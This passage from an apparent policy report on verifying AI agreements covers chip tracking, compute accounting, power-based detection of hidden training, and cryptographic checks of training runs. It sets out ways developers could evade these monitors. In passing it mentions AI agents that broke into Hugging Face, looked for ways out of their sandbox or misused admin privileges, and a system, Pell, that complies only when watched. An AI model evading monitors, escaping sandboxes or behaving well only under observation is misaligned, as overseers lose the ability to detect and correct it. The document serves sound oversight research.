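The next step is to locate the chips and track their movements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends following advanced chips from the factory onwards, because fewer than 20 plants make them. A registry would then record each sale, and cameras and guarded exits would show whether chips left a data centre. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is close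 by. This fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because a device elsewhere could then answer in its place.

Someone then has to record how many hours each server runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests putting sealed electricity meters on the equipment that powers each server, with cameras to catch anyone tampering with them. Inspectors would also look for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

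To reconcile those hours with declared work, inspectors calculate how much computation each declared job should have needed from the model's size and the amount of data. They then compare the total with what the chips could have done. They can test the declarations by re-running parts of the declared jobs on a computer both sides trust.

Some computing power will always be unaccounted for, because jobs crash and engineers forget to write things down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists increasingly severe responses to a suspicious gap: inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate one part of the site, demand more intrusive checks, or have the cluster paused.

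| Step | What one visit can settle | What needs a running record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count and identify chips | Which chips were there that day | Deliveries, removals and replacements |
| Locate them | That they were in this building | That they stayed there |
| Record their hours | That the meters work and cover every server | The hours themselves |
| Reconcile hours with work | Past months, if someone protected the records | Every month after the visit |
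| Investigate the remainder | Gaps that have already appeared | Gaps that appear later |

### A 5% gap

Suppose an invented developer has a cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the developer achieves 40% of that peak. In 30 days, or 2.59 million seconds, the cluster does

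100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (2.59 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Now suppose that inspectors can account for 95% of the chips. The other 5,000 together do 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, so they reach 10²⁵ FLOP in

10²⁵ / (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 58 days

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The 5% of computing power left unaccounted for here is enough to train six such models a year.

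| Share of chips unaccounted for | Number of chips | Days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 500 | 579 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 289 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 58 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 29 |

To rule out a hidden run of that size within a year, inspectors would have to get the remainder below about 0.8%.

Even if inspectors know exactly how many chips ran and for how long, they still need to know how fast the chips ran. If this developer declares 40% of peak speed but achieves 44%, the undeclared computation reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, even with every chip-hour accounted for. Inspectors could guard against this by assuming a high speed and requiring the developer to account for all the computation it implies. But if they assume 50% and the developer honestly achieves 40%, 10²⁵ FLOP will appear unexplained every 12 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes estimating what speed is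 achievable in practice and helping slower developers reach it, with compensation if necessary.

Accounting for computing power to within 1% looks hard. While training its Llama 3 model, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day, partly because chips run differently in the afternoon heat. Inspectors could average out this variation with a month of readings, but not with one afternoon's.

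The same power readings can also match more than one workload. For example, one server's reading might match either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while a second server's matches either 200 units of A or 100 of B. A developer could run 200 units of B on the first server and 200 of A on the second, then declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, and the declaration would match the readings. The remedy is to require that declared work be assigned to servers in a roughly efficient way, since an honest developer would not choose the wasteful arrangement.

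### Using one visit as a baseline

Besides installing the meters, an inspector can use a single visit to set a baseline for the running record. MIRI's report describes an inspector who gets temporary access to the code, confirms that the chips are doing permitted work, and records their power draw during that work. Afterwards the inspector needs no access to the code and only watches for readings that depart from the baseline.

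In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one Nvidia chip. He clamped a sensor around a supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, answered prompts or trained a small model. He fitted a detector only to the permitted work, idling and answering prompts, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. In one test he hid bursts of training, lasting five seconds to four minutes, inside ordinary work. The detector caught all 188 bursts he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

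This result is much better than one might expect from a sensor on a cable, but it depends entirely on the baseline. Kimpson's detector used some of the recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and others to set its alarm level. When he added 90 seconds of training to the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed a run in which training shared the chip with permitted work. It still flagged ordinary, undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a routine check would have suggested that it was working.

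The detector can fail even if nobody cheats. In another test, the recordings it learned from left out idle time, while those used to set its alarm level included it. The detector then missed all 188 bursts, again without any sign of trouble.

An inspector who records the baseline carelessly in March could make the monitoring worthless for the rest of the year. A good baseline would let the March visit support a conclusion about September, which few other findings from that visit could do. It is unclear how far this extends to a real cluster, because Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, about a thousandth as many as frontier models, and he did not test an operator that adapts its disguise to the detector.

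### Which compute to leave out

MIRI's report excludes hardware that could not contribute to a large training run, based on the type and number of chips. This avoids the need to audit every games console.

MIRI's report takes its definition of the relevant chips from American export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance for its size, and whether the manufacturer markets it for data centres. This definition excludes most ordinary processors and most graphics chips in home computers. The report considers cut-offs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 H100s but does not choose among them. The right number depends on whether the rules cover pretraining alone or later training too, how quickly algorithms improve, how well developers can train across separate sites, and how much intrusion people will accept. The report predicts that the amount of compute that needs monitoring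 will grow.

A middle category consists of chips that are powerful enough for training but poorly connected. Chips training one model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips answering customers' questions need to send out only text. MIRI's report suggests dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors could confirm this arrangement by checking the cables and leaving cameras in place, without reading any code. The slow connections would hinder some legitimate work, such as generating video.

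An operator that does no AI work has an easier way to account for its computing power. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, it could use suitable hardware to combine the records of a month's jobs into a single statement that none of them was AI work.

These exclusions matter less for a frontier developer than for a country, because nearly all of the developer's chips are the kind the rules cover and its sites are large. The developer could reasonably ask for lighter monitoring of the chips it uses only to serve customers.

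### Developers' ledgers and chip-location rules

Developers must already keep some of these accounts. The industry normally bills for computing in chip-hours, and a scheduler can't assign chips without a record of who has them. Meta could notice a 1–2% daily variation only because it was measuring closely. Outsiders mostly don't know how complete any developer's internal ledger is. A billing ledger shows which team had the chips and for how long, which is less than an inspector wants, and the company can edit it. Opening such a ledger to outsiders and protecting it from later changes would still be an inexpensive way to start.

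Governments have paid more attention to where chips are, mainly because the United States wants to keep them from China. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act, which is not yet law, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

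Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. The same week, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can show American auditors where the chips are.

A chip's location alone does not stop a restricted customer from using it remotely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in other countries' data centres. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes such renting as a loophole.

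The chip-tracking rules would not reveal an undeclared run by an American developer on its own chips in the United States. They cover exports, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. The rules help compute accounting only indirectly. If manufacturers get used to tracking chips after sale, inspectors will have a chip inventory that the developer didn't compile.

### What could defeat the accounts

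A developer might spread a run over many sites. MIRI's report gives the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres, and suggests that a government intent on cheating would willingly pay 30% more to do this. Each site would need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. In 2023 some 500 data centres around the world already had more than 10 megawatts, so searching for suspicious buildings is a weak method. But dividing the chips doesn't reduce their number, so accounts that cover everything a developer owns or rents will show the same missing chip-hours however many sites are used.

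Better algorithms are a harder problem. MIRI's report uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, and the 5,000 missing chips in the example could do that training in under a week. The tolerable gap in the accounts would shrink from 0.8% to less than 0.1%, which would require far more precision than the meters seem likely to provide.

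*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concedes that no compute rule can hold back a particular ability forever. It treats verification as a way to watch the frontier, so that people can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. That aim is reasonable. Whoever has the most compute also benefits from better algorithms, so the most capable models should still come from the largest runs. But this approach won't satisfy someone who worries about one specific ability, whatever the size of the training run that produces it.

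Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty. Much of the work in such a run consists of the model attempting tasks, which on the chip looks like serving a customer. A developer could do this part on chips it declares as serving customers and update the weights on a small cluster elsewhere. This could work even over a slow connection. A hypothetical model with 200 billion weights takes up about 400 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so sending an updated copy at 100 megabytes a second would take a little over an hour. That delay would be far too long for pretraining, but it might be tolerable when each task takes an agent several hours.

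Kimpson's detector helps somewhat here because his hidden bursts were also training mixed with ordinary work. Detectors trained on examples of cheating have done less well. In two other studies he cites, detection of some disguised fine-tuning fell to 43% in the first and to between 48% and 88% in the second. A further test in the second study restored it to at least 98%. But chips that only attempt tasks might evade all these detectors, because their work closely resembles the developer's declared work of serving customers. Inspectors could instead count how often new weights arrive. There is no obvious reason to send a new copy every hour to a service that gives customers the same model for weeks. Inspectors could also compare the text the chips produced with what customers received.

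Some chips may also be undeclared. American prosecutors have charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At a hypothetical $30,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 3,300 chips, or two-thirds of the 5,000 in the example.

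A developer will cheat wherever detection is least likely, so if inspectors would catch 95% of hidden runs on declared chips but 30% of those on undeclared ones, they should expect to catch only 30%. They can raise that rate by checking the developer's inventory against its suppliers' deliveries and its payments to cloud companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers would notify an authority before a large run, and cloud companies would check for that notice before renting out compute. The board also warns that developers could rent in a country outside the system. Employees may also help by reporting violations. A bill that has passed the Senate would give people who report chip smuggling 10–30% of the resulting fines, but it wouldn't cover someone who reports an undeclared training run on legally bought chips.

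Finally, companies don't want to reveal what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that inspectors can do most of the accounting without seeing code or weights. A list of chips is less sensitive than a record of their use. Inspectors could read the meters on site under the developer's supervision, as nuclear inspectors do, and run the comparison on a sealed computer that outputs only whether the totals match. Existing chips have some features for such confidential checks, but according to the paper, attackers with a state's resources would probably be able to break current versions.

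Compute accounting seems able to find a large undeclared pretraining run at a company that has agreed to continuous metering and buys its chips openly. There is much less reason to expect it to find a modest reinforcement-learning run that starts from an existing checkpoint.

### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed another quantity for developers to track and limit. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text that the developer kept out of its training data. The measurement uses the base model, as it stands after pretraining. For N tokens of text it is

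L = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p for each token)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. The middle column below converts the published figures into the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | What OpenAI associates with it |
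| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further major abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a stated milestone in monitoring their models. According to PYMNTS, he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

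Perplexity is an attractive measure because it captures a result of training, whereas FLOP measure an input. A developer that finds an algorithm three times as efficient could train a much better model while staying under a FLOP limit, but the model's perplexity would be lower. Perplexity also falls gradually during a run, so an observer could see it approaching a limit.

OpenAI acknowledges four weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. First, developers use different test data, so their scores are hard to compare. Second, perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Third, no text is fully predictable, so there is a lowest possible score. Nobody knows what it is, so small improvements may come to mean large gains in ability. Fourth, the score leaves out progress made after pretraining.

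That last weakness is serious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the progress in between came from reinforcement learning and the move to models that reason at length. A perplexity limit would have registered almost none of that progress, and it would have given no information about the reinforcement-learning runs whose agents broke into Hugging Face.

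Comparing companies is easier. Models cut text into tokens differently, and the score is an average per token. Suppose one model cuts a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and scores 0.8, while another cuts it into 200 and scores 1.0. Both total 200 over the whole text, so they predicted it equally well. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, as Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for its own base model, which can be compared directly with OpenAI's figure because Microsoft uses the same tokens as OpenAI and had permission to use its test data.

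OpenAI measured its published scores on its internal codebase, which it could not realistically share with every competitor and regulator. Its proposal doesn't name anyone to check the scores. An outside verifier would need text that no developer has seen, access to each base model before further training, and the ability to run the test itself. The evaluators now working inside some companies could do this if their agreements cover base models.

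Developers normally want good test scores, and the danger is that the test text leaks into the training data. A developer that had crossed a limit would want a worse score, and could get one by handing over an older checkpoint. The verifier would therefore have to confirm that the model it tested was the one the developer went on to use. A visit could settle that permanently for one base model, because a finished checkpoint doesn't change. It couldn't show that the developer had no better model somewhere else. To check that, the verifier would have to go back to counting chips and hours.

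## Checking what a training run did

Compute accounting does not show what the chips computed. If equipment recorded evidence about every training run, outsiders could check the September run by examining the evidence from September. The March inspectors would only need to confirm that the equipment worked, covered every chip and would resist tampering.

### Snapshots, transcripts and a list of chips

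In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) set out an early design for checking what a training run did. The design assumes a developer that will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply. It has parts on the chip, in the data centre and in the supply chain.

The chip's firmware, built-in software that the owner can't freely replace, pauses the work at random moments and copies the weights in the chip's memory. If the developer knew the moments in advance, it could load innocent weights just before each one. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each copy, or snapshot, contains only that chip's share. The developer keeps the snapshot because it contains trade secrets, and the firmware stores a cryptographic commitment to the snapshot in a place the developer can't edit.

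A commitment fixes the contents of a file without revealing them, like a prediction in a sealed envelope. The firmware makes one with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one digit in the file produces an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string or to recover the file from the string. When the developer later hands over the file, anyone can recalculate the string and compare it with the original.

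One string can also represent a large collection. The developer hashes each of a billion training documents, hashes the resulting strings in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one string remains. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. To show that a particular document was in the collection, the developer reveals it and about 30 intermediate strings, while keeping the other documents secret.

In the data centre, the developer keeps a transcript of each run, which includes its settings, its training data in the order used, and regular checkpoints. When inspectors find a commitment to a snapshot on a chip, the developer must supply the transcript of the run that produced that snapshot. A snapshot contains millions or billions of numbers, so it should be very hard to invent a different run that would produce exactly the same ones. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can determine how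 much compute the run used, what data went into it, and how much of the run was reinforcement learning.

The supply-chain part is a directory of who owns each chip, which lets inspectors choose chips at random. They check each chip's serial number, collect its stored commitments and look for physical damage. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its security, but most ways of doing so leave marks.

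The number of chips to inspect is manageable for large runs. Take a developer with 100,000 H100 chips and a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP. At peak speed, a year-long run of that size would occupy 314 chips, or 0.314% of them. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. For a 90% chance of finding one from the run, inspectors need about

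ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00314 × 0.95) ≈ 770 chips a year

Snapshots from before the run crossed the limit prove nothing, so Shavit promises this detection rate only for runs that reach twice the limit.

Many chips already sold lack the security features the design needs, and the firmware can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Some chips would have to be exempt, so the assurance would cover only the rest.

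### Re-running parts of a run

Inspectors also need a way to tell whether a transcript is genuine. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. Shavit starts from a 2021 method called proof-of-learning, which its inventors designed to settle who owns a model. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The verifier picks some intervals at random, retrains from the checkpoint at the start of each one on the recorded data, and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint.

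If a developer forged 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals, a verifier who re-ran 60 at random would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one forgery, using 6% of the run's compute. But if only one interval were forged, the verifier would miss it 94% of the time, and one may be enough to conceal something important.

Researchers have also found ways to forge transcripts that pass the original test. An AI developer has advantages that the 2021 method did not consider, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more computing power on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit leaves a provably secure check to future work but suggests several obstacles for a forger:

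- Inspectors keep some of their tests secret, so the developer has to commit to a transcript without knowing how they will examine it.
- Each run starts from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short recorded number. A developer then can't present one long run as several short ones.
- The developer commits to its settings and data before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the snapshots will contain.

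In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of its own training data during the run, so it is unclear how a developer could commit to that data in advance.

Developers would not want inspectors to read their transcripts. The re-running could happen on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust and that reports only whether the checks passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system could do some of the reading there and release only a harmless conclusion. The system would have to be capable enough for the job, trustworthy, and hard to manipulate with text planted in the records.

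### Why the same run gives different numbers

Proof-of-learning accepts a result that is close but not identical because the same training run, with the same data and settings, can give slightly different weights on different hardware. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, and rounding makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01.

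A chip adds many numbers in parallel. Different types of chip divide the work differently and fetch data from memory at different speeds, so they add in different orders, which changes how the sums are rounded. These tiny differences grow over a training run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), trained the same image classifier on each of three types of chip, with the same software and random seed. The models' accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%.

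This complicates verification, because if inspectors accept results that are close but not identical, a forger can exploit that tolerance. Inspectors can't compare hashes either, since a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash.

Srivastava and colleagues remove the differences between chips by doing the arithmetic with extra digits and rounding after each layer of the model. Usually the chips disagree only in the digits that rounding discards. Occasionally their results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer records which way it rounded, and an auditor whose own result is close to the boundary copies the trainer's choice. The auditor needed to correct only 20 to 25 numbers per training step and ended up with exactly the same weights as the trainer.

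The trainer and the auditor both hash their checkpoints as they go. If their final hashes differ, they can find the disputed step by binary search. With 1,024 checkpoints, they first compare the middle one. If it matches, the disagreement started later, and otherwise it started earlier. After about ten comparisons, they reach two neighbouring checkpoints and agree only on the earlier one. A judge with a modest computer can then re-run the training between those two checkpoints and see who is wrong, so an auditor can't discredit a trainer with a vague accusation.

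The scheme is called optimistic because clients accept a model unless someone challenges it. In the tests, training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. For a language model with 117 million weights, the rounding records took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights, as proof-of-learning does.

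Unlike proof-of-learning, this scheme requires the auditor to repeat the entire run. For the hypothetical run of 8.3 million chip-hours, an audit at those rates would take 11 to 14 million chip-hours, so only another company or a government with a frontier-sized cluster could do it. Srivastava and colleagues also left distributed training to future work, and every frontier run is distributed across many chips.

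*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) avoids repeating the whole training run. At every update, its software records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, and links each entry to the previous one so that nobody can insert an update later. It then replays a random selection of updates. The fingerprint is designed so that a change small enough to be rare in the replays would probably alter it, while a change that leaves it intact would have to touch many weights. A verifier can also ask whether a particular text, such as the answers to a test, was in the training data.

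For a model with two billion weights, this took at most 19% more time and 11% more memory. But the fast version assumes that the trainer can't forge or alter a scrambled program running on the trainer's own machines. That assumption may be good enough for a research leaderboard, which is what Liu and Sharma built the method for, but it is a strong one to make about a frontier developer with something to hide.

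Other researchers accept the numerical differences and try to measure them. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training optimised for speed. It instead compares the corrections computed at selected steps and allows as much variation as hardware normally produces in an honest run.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a man who can't tell red from green holds a ball of each colour. He puts them behind his back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. If a friend correctly tells him twenty times in a row whether he swapped them, he can be confident that the balls are different without learning which one is red. Someone who was guessing would get all twenty right about once in a million attempts.

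A developer could similarly prove that it trained a model by the declared method on the data it committed to, while keeping the data, method and weights secret. Nobody would need to repeat the run or trust an auditor with the files. *zkDL* (2023) describes itself as the first such proof for training a neural network. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proofs of single training steps can be combined into one certificate for a whole run.

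The difficulty is the amount of computation these proofs require. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, while their own method took six seconds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates the overhead at about 500,000 times the computation used for training. At that rate, the same chips would need nearly 1,400 years to prove one day of training. Most of these systems also work only with exact whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a converted version of the calculation rather than the one the chips performed.

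In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could bring the developer's overhead down to 2–10%. It would work as follows:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to its method, data and starting weights, and proves that one real training step follows from them.
2. During training, the chips run in a mode that gives identical results every time, and the developer publishes commitments to selected intermediate results.
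3. Recording devices controlled by the auditor hash the traffic between servers. Without them, the developer could publish commitments for an imaginary run while the chips did something else.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer repeats each one on ordinary chips and proves that a sample of the numbers matches both the commitments and the recorded traffic.

Most of the saving comes from checking samples and from keeping the training itself outside the proof. If 1% of the numbers in a table are wrong, a random sample of 4,605 misses all of them with a probability of

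0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The proofs could also include a running total of FLOP. A developer that had committed to a ceiling could not produce a valid proof for any step beyond it, which makes this a nearly ideal way to check the claim that a single run stayed within the limit.

The 2–10% is an estimate. Its largest component, the overhead of making the chips give identical results, comes from measurements on a model with 7 billion weights running on eight chips. Some common ways of dividing a model among chips would add more overhead. Nobody has built the whole system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is producing a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of training that calculates how to correct each weight. By their account, nobody has done this for a complete language model in the chips' own arithmetic, and their first target is a model with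 only a million weights. They say failure there would force them to redesign the protocol.

The design also covers only pretraining of the simplest kind of model. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs across several data centres, or models that use only part of their weights for each token, as many recent ones do. These are described as extensions, but OpenAI's agents learned through reinforcement learning to look for ways out of their sandbox.

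Even honest developers would fail some checks, because chips occasionally make silent errors and a single error looks the same as tampering. At the rates Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite, the hypothetical run of 8.3 million chip-hours would contain between 80 and 800 silent errors. An inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would soon lose the developer's cooperation, but one who excused every mismatch would let a dishonest developer pass off tampering as chip error.

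### Training or serving customers?

Before agreeing to lighter monitoring of the chips that serve customers, outsiders would need to know that a cluster declared for inference (running a finished model) isn't also used for training.

Training leaves physical traces that inference doesn't. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as producing an answer, and updating the weights moves a lot of data with little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips.

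In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for such traces in nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. Across nine types of chip, their software correctly classified 98.2% of workloads as training or not. It mistook about 3% of non-training workloads for training. If a developer used 10,000 chips only to serve customers, that rate would produce about 300 false alarms per check.

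The chip's own readings are useful only if the operator can't falsify them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured the current with a probe on the supply cable, and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. In both studies, as mentioned earlier, detectors did worse against some disguised fine-tuning. But the four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28–69%, so a hidden run would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours, which makes it easier to find by compute accounting.

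Kimpson's detector, which learns only what permitted work looks like, can stop working without any sign. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves and checking whether the detector flags it. The working detector flagged all of the known training, while one that had learned from incomplete recordings flagged 0.17%. The test doesn't reveal every fault, but an inspector could repeat it on each visit in a few minutes.

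All three studies attached their detectors to individual chips or servers. Measuring a whole site at its electricity supply would be much less intrusive, but there is little data to test this on, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) had to use simulated readings.

Inspecting the weights would be more direct than measuring power use. Shavit suggests using the weight snapshots for this. A snapshot that matched no declared model would need an explanation.

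Outsiders can nearly show that a single chip isn't training if its operator isn't trying very hard to evade detection. Nobody has shown this for a large inference cluster whose operator adapts to the detector. Even a perfect detector would leave open the reinforcement-learning loophole described earlier, because chips that only attempt tasks are doing inference.

### What outsiders would have to trust

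Each of these methods moves trust from the developer to something else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough by itself. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on people: whistleblowing, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

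In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust. Network taps would record all the work, and the verifier would receive only hashes. The developer would keep the underlying data and, when challenged, feed a random part of it into a sealed room of computers that re-run the work. Each side would supply some of the equipment and check the other's results. The design could use existing AI chips, and Cankaya hopes it would add less than 10% to their cost, ideally less than 1%, but it needs cameras, guards and frequent inspections of the wiring.

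| What outsiders must trust | Proposals that rely on it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chip and its firmware | Shavit | The closest view of what ran | The owner has the chip, and the supplier may not be trustworthy |
| A program on the developer's machines | Liu and Sharma | No new hardware | The developer controls the machines |
| Network recorders | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues; Cankaya | Can be added to existing clusters | May miss traffic inside a server; someone must guard them |
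| Power sensors | Kimpson; Gargiulo and Kulp | Independent of the developer's software | Show the kind of work but not its content |
| Staff, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies | The personnel layers | Available now | Depends on who knows and who will talk |

The personnel layers work best against large conspiracies. If each person who knows about a hidden run has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one person reports it is 64% with 20 people but only 23% with five. A small reinforcement-learning run might need no more than five people.

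Combining layers helps if they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5% if their failures were independent, but far fewer if one contractor had installed all the equipment.

All of these proposals still require visits, because someone has to confirm that the taps are on the right cables, that the sensors cover every server and that nobody has opened the seals. Inspectors are good at checking physical facts like these, and seals and cameras can show whether anything has changed between visits, as they do for nuclear material.

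### What a perfect record would leave out

Even if all of this worked and outsiders had proof of every operation in the September run, they would not know whether the resulting model was safe.

OpenAI's faulty social-media task rewarded an agent for misusing its browser's administrator privileges. A zero-knowledge proof that OpenAI had followed its declared training method would have been valid despite this fault. Someone reading the transcript could have found the episode, but they would have had to pick it out of an enormous number of others and recognise what it would teach the model.

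*Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about rules in general. Inspectors might prove that a model stayed under a rule's limit on operations or test scores, but the rule might still fail to address the danger it was meant to address.

Ordinary paperwork for the procedure claim can be backdated. Commitments prevent this by requiring the developer to give an outsider a hash of each sign-off before the run begins. Pell, which complies only while someone is watching, would then have to skip the review in a way that any later auditor could see, or have someone sign without looking. Commitments don't help against signing without looking, so auditors would still have to plant faulty environments and count how many the reviewers catch.

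### How ready the methods are in late 2026

| Method | Furthest test or use | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commitments to files | Routine in ordinary software | Developers who make them for every run |
| Snapshots by the chip | A design | Firmware from chipmakers and a secure transcript check |
| Exact re-execution | 117 million weights | Training spread over many chips |
| Fingerprints with random replays | 2 billion weights | A recorder that the developer can't forge |
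| Zero-knowledge proof of frontier pretraining | A costed design | A proof of the backward pass |
| Detecting training from power | Single chips and small servers | Large clusters and operators who adapt |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Established in other fields | Evidence of how well they would work here |

Two billion weights is about a hundredth the size of the hypothetical model in earlier examples, and frontier training is also harder in other ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a plausible answer to every practical problem it identifies, but predicts that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

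Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable first version of their system is about 36 months away, which would mean mid-2029, and expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years. Brundage and colleagues call for heavy investment and hope to reach the highest assurance level in late 2027. Even with that investment, their date looks optimistic next to these figures and the five years that Harack and colleagues at Oxford estimated in 2025.

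Auditors can't yet properly check a frontier run by re-running it, but developers could start making commitments now, which would cost very little. If the developer keeps the files, auditors could return to the September 2026 run in 2030 with better methods.

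## Evaluators working inside the developer

Equipment that can check a whole frontier training run is years away, but developers can host outside evaluators now. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises and with roughly the permissions of an employee who does similar work. If they stay until the next training run starts, outsiders have less need to guess about that run from an earlier inspection.

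### Fixed, flexible and continuous stays

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the policy research organisation GovAI, compare three lengths of stay for evaluators. A fixed assessment ends on an agreed date, so both sides can plan staffing and supervision around it. But they have to choose the date before the evaluators understand the systems, and a deadline discourages evaluators from pursuing a surprising finding in the last week.

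A flexible assessment ends when the evaluators have met agreed criteria, such as having enough evidence to answer each question with a stated level of confidence. This gives them time to repair a broken test and run it again, but the costs are harder to predict, and the two sides may disagree about how much evidence is enough. After the evaluators leave, nobody outside the developer is watching for changes.

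Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators work inside the company continuously. The evaluators would see changes as they happen, could investigate an incident without negotiating a new contract, and would have to learn the company's systems only once. They could also check that a repair still works three months later. Charnock and colleagues concede that occasional reviews might give similar assurance for less money where systems change slowly, but they expect few such cases at frontier developers.

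The earlier worked example, with its 10% monthly chance of a material change, gives an idea of how much a continuous stay could add. Suppose that evaluators stay on site after the clean report, notice a share s of those changes, and announce each one they notice. If they have announced none after t months, the outsider's belief is

0.80 + 0.127 × [0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − s))]ᵗ

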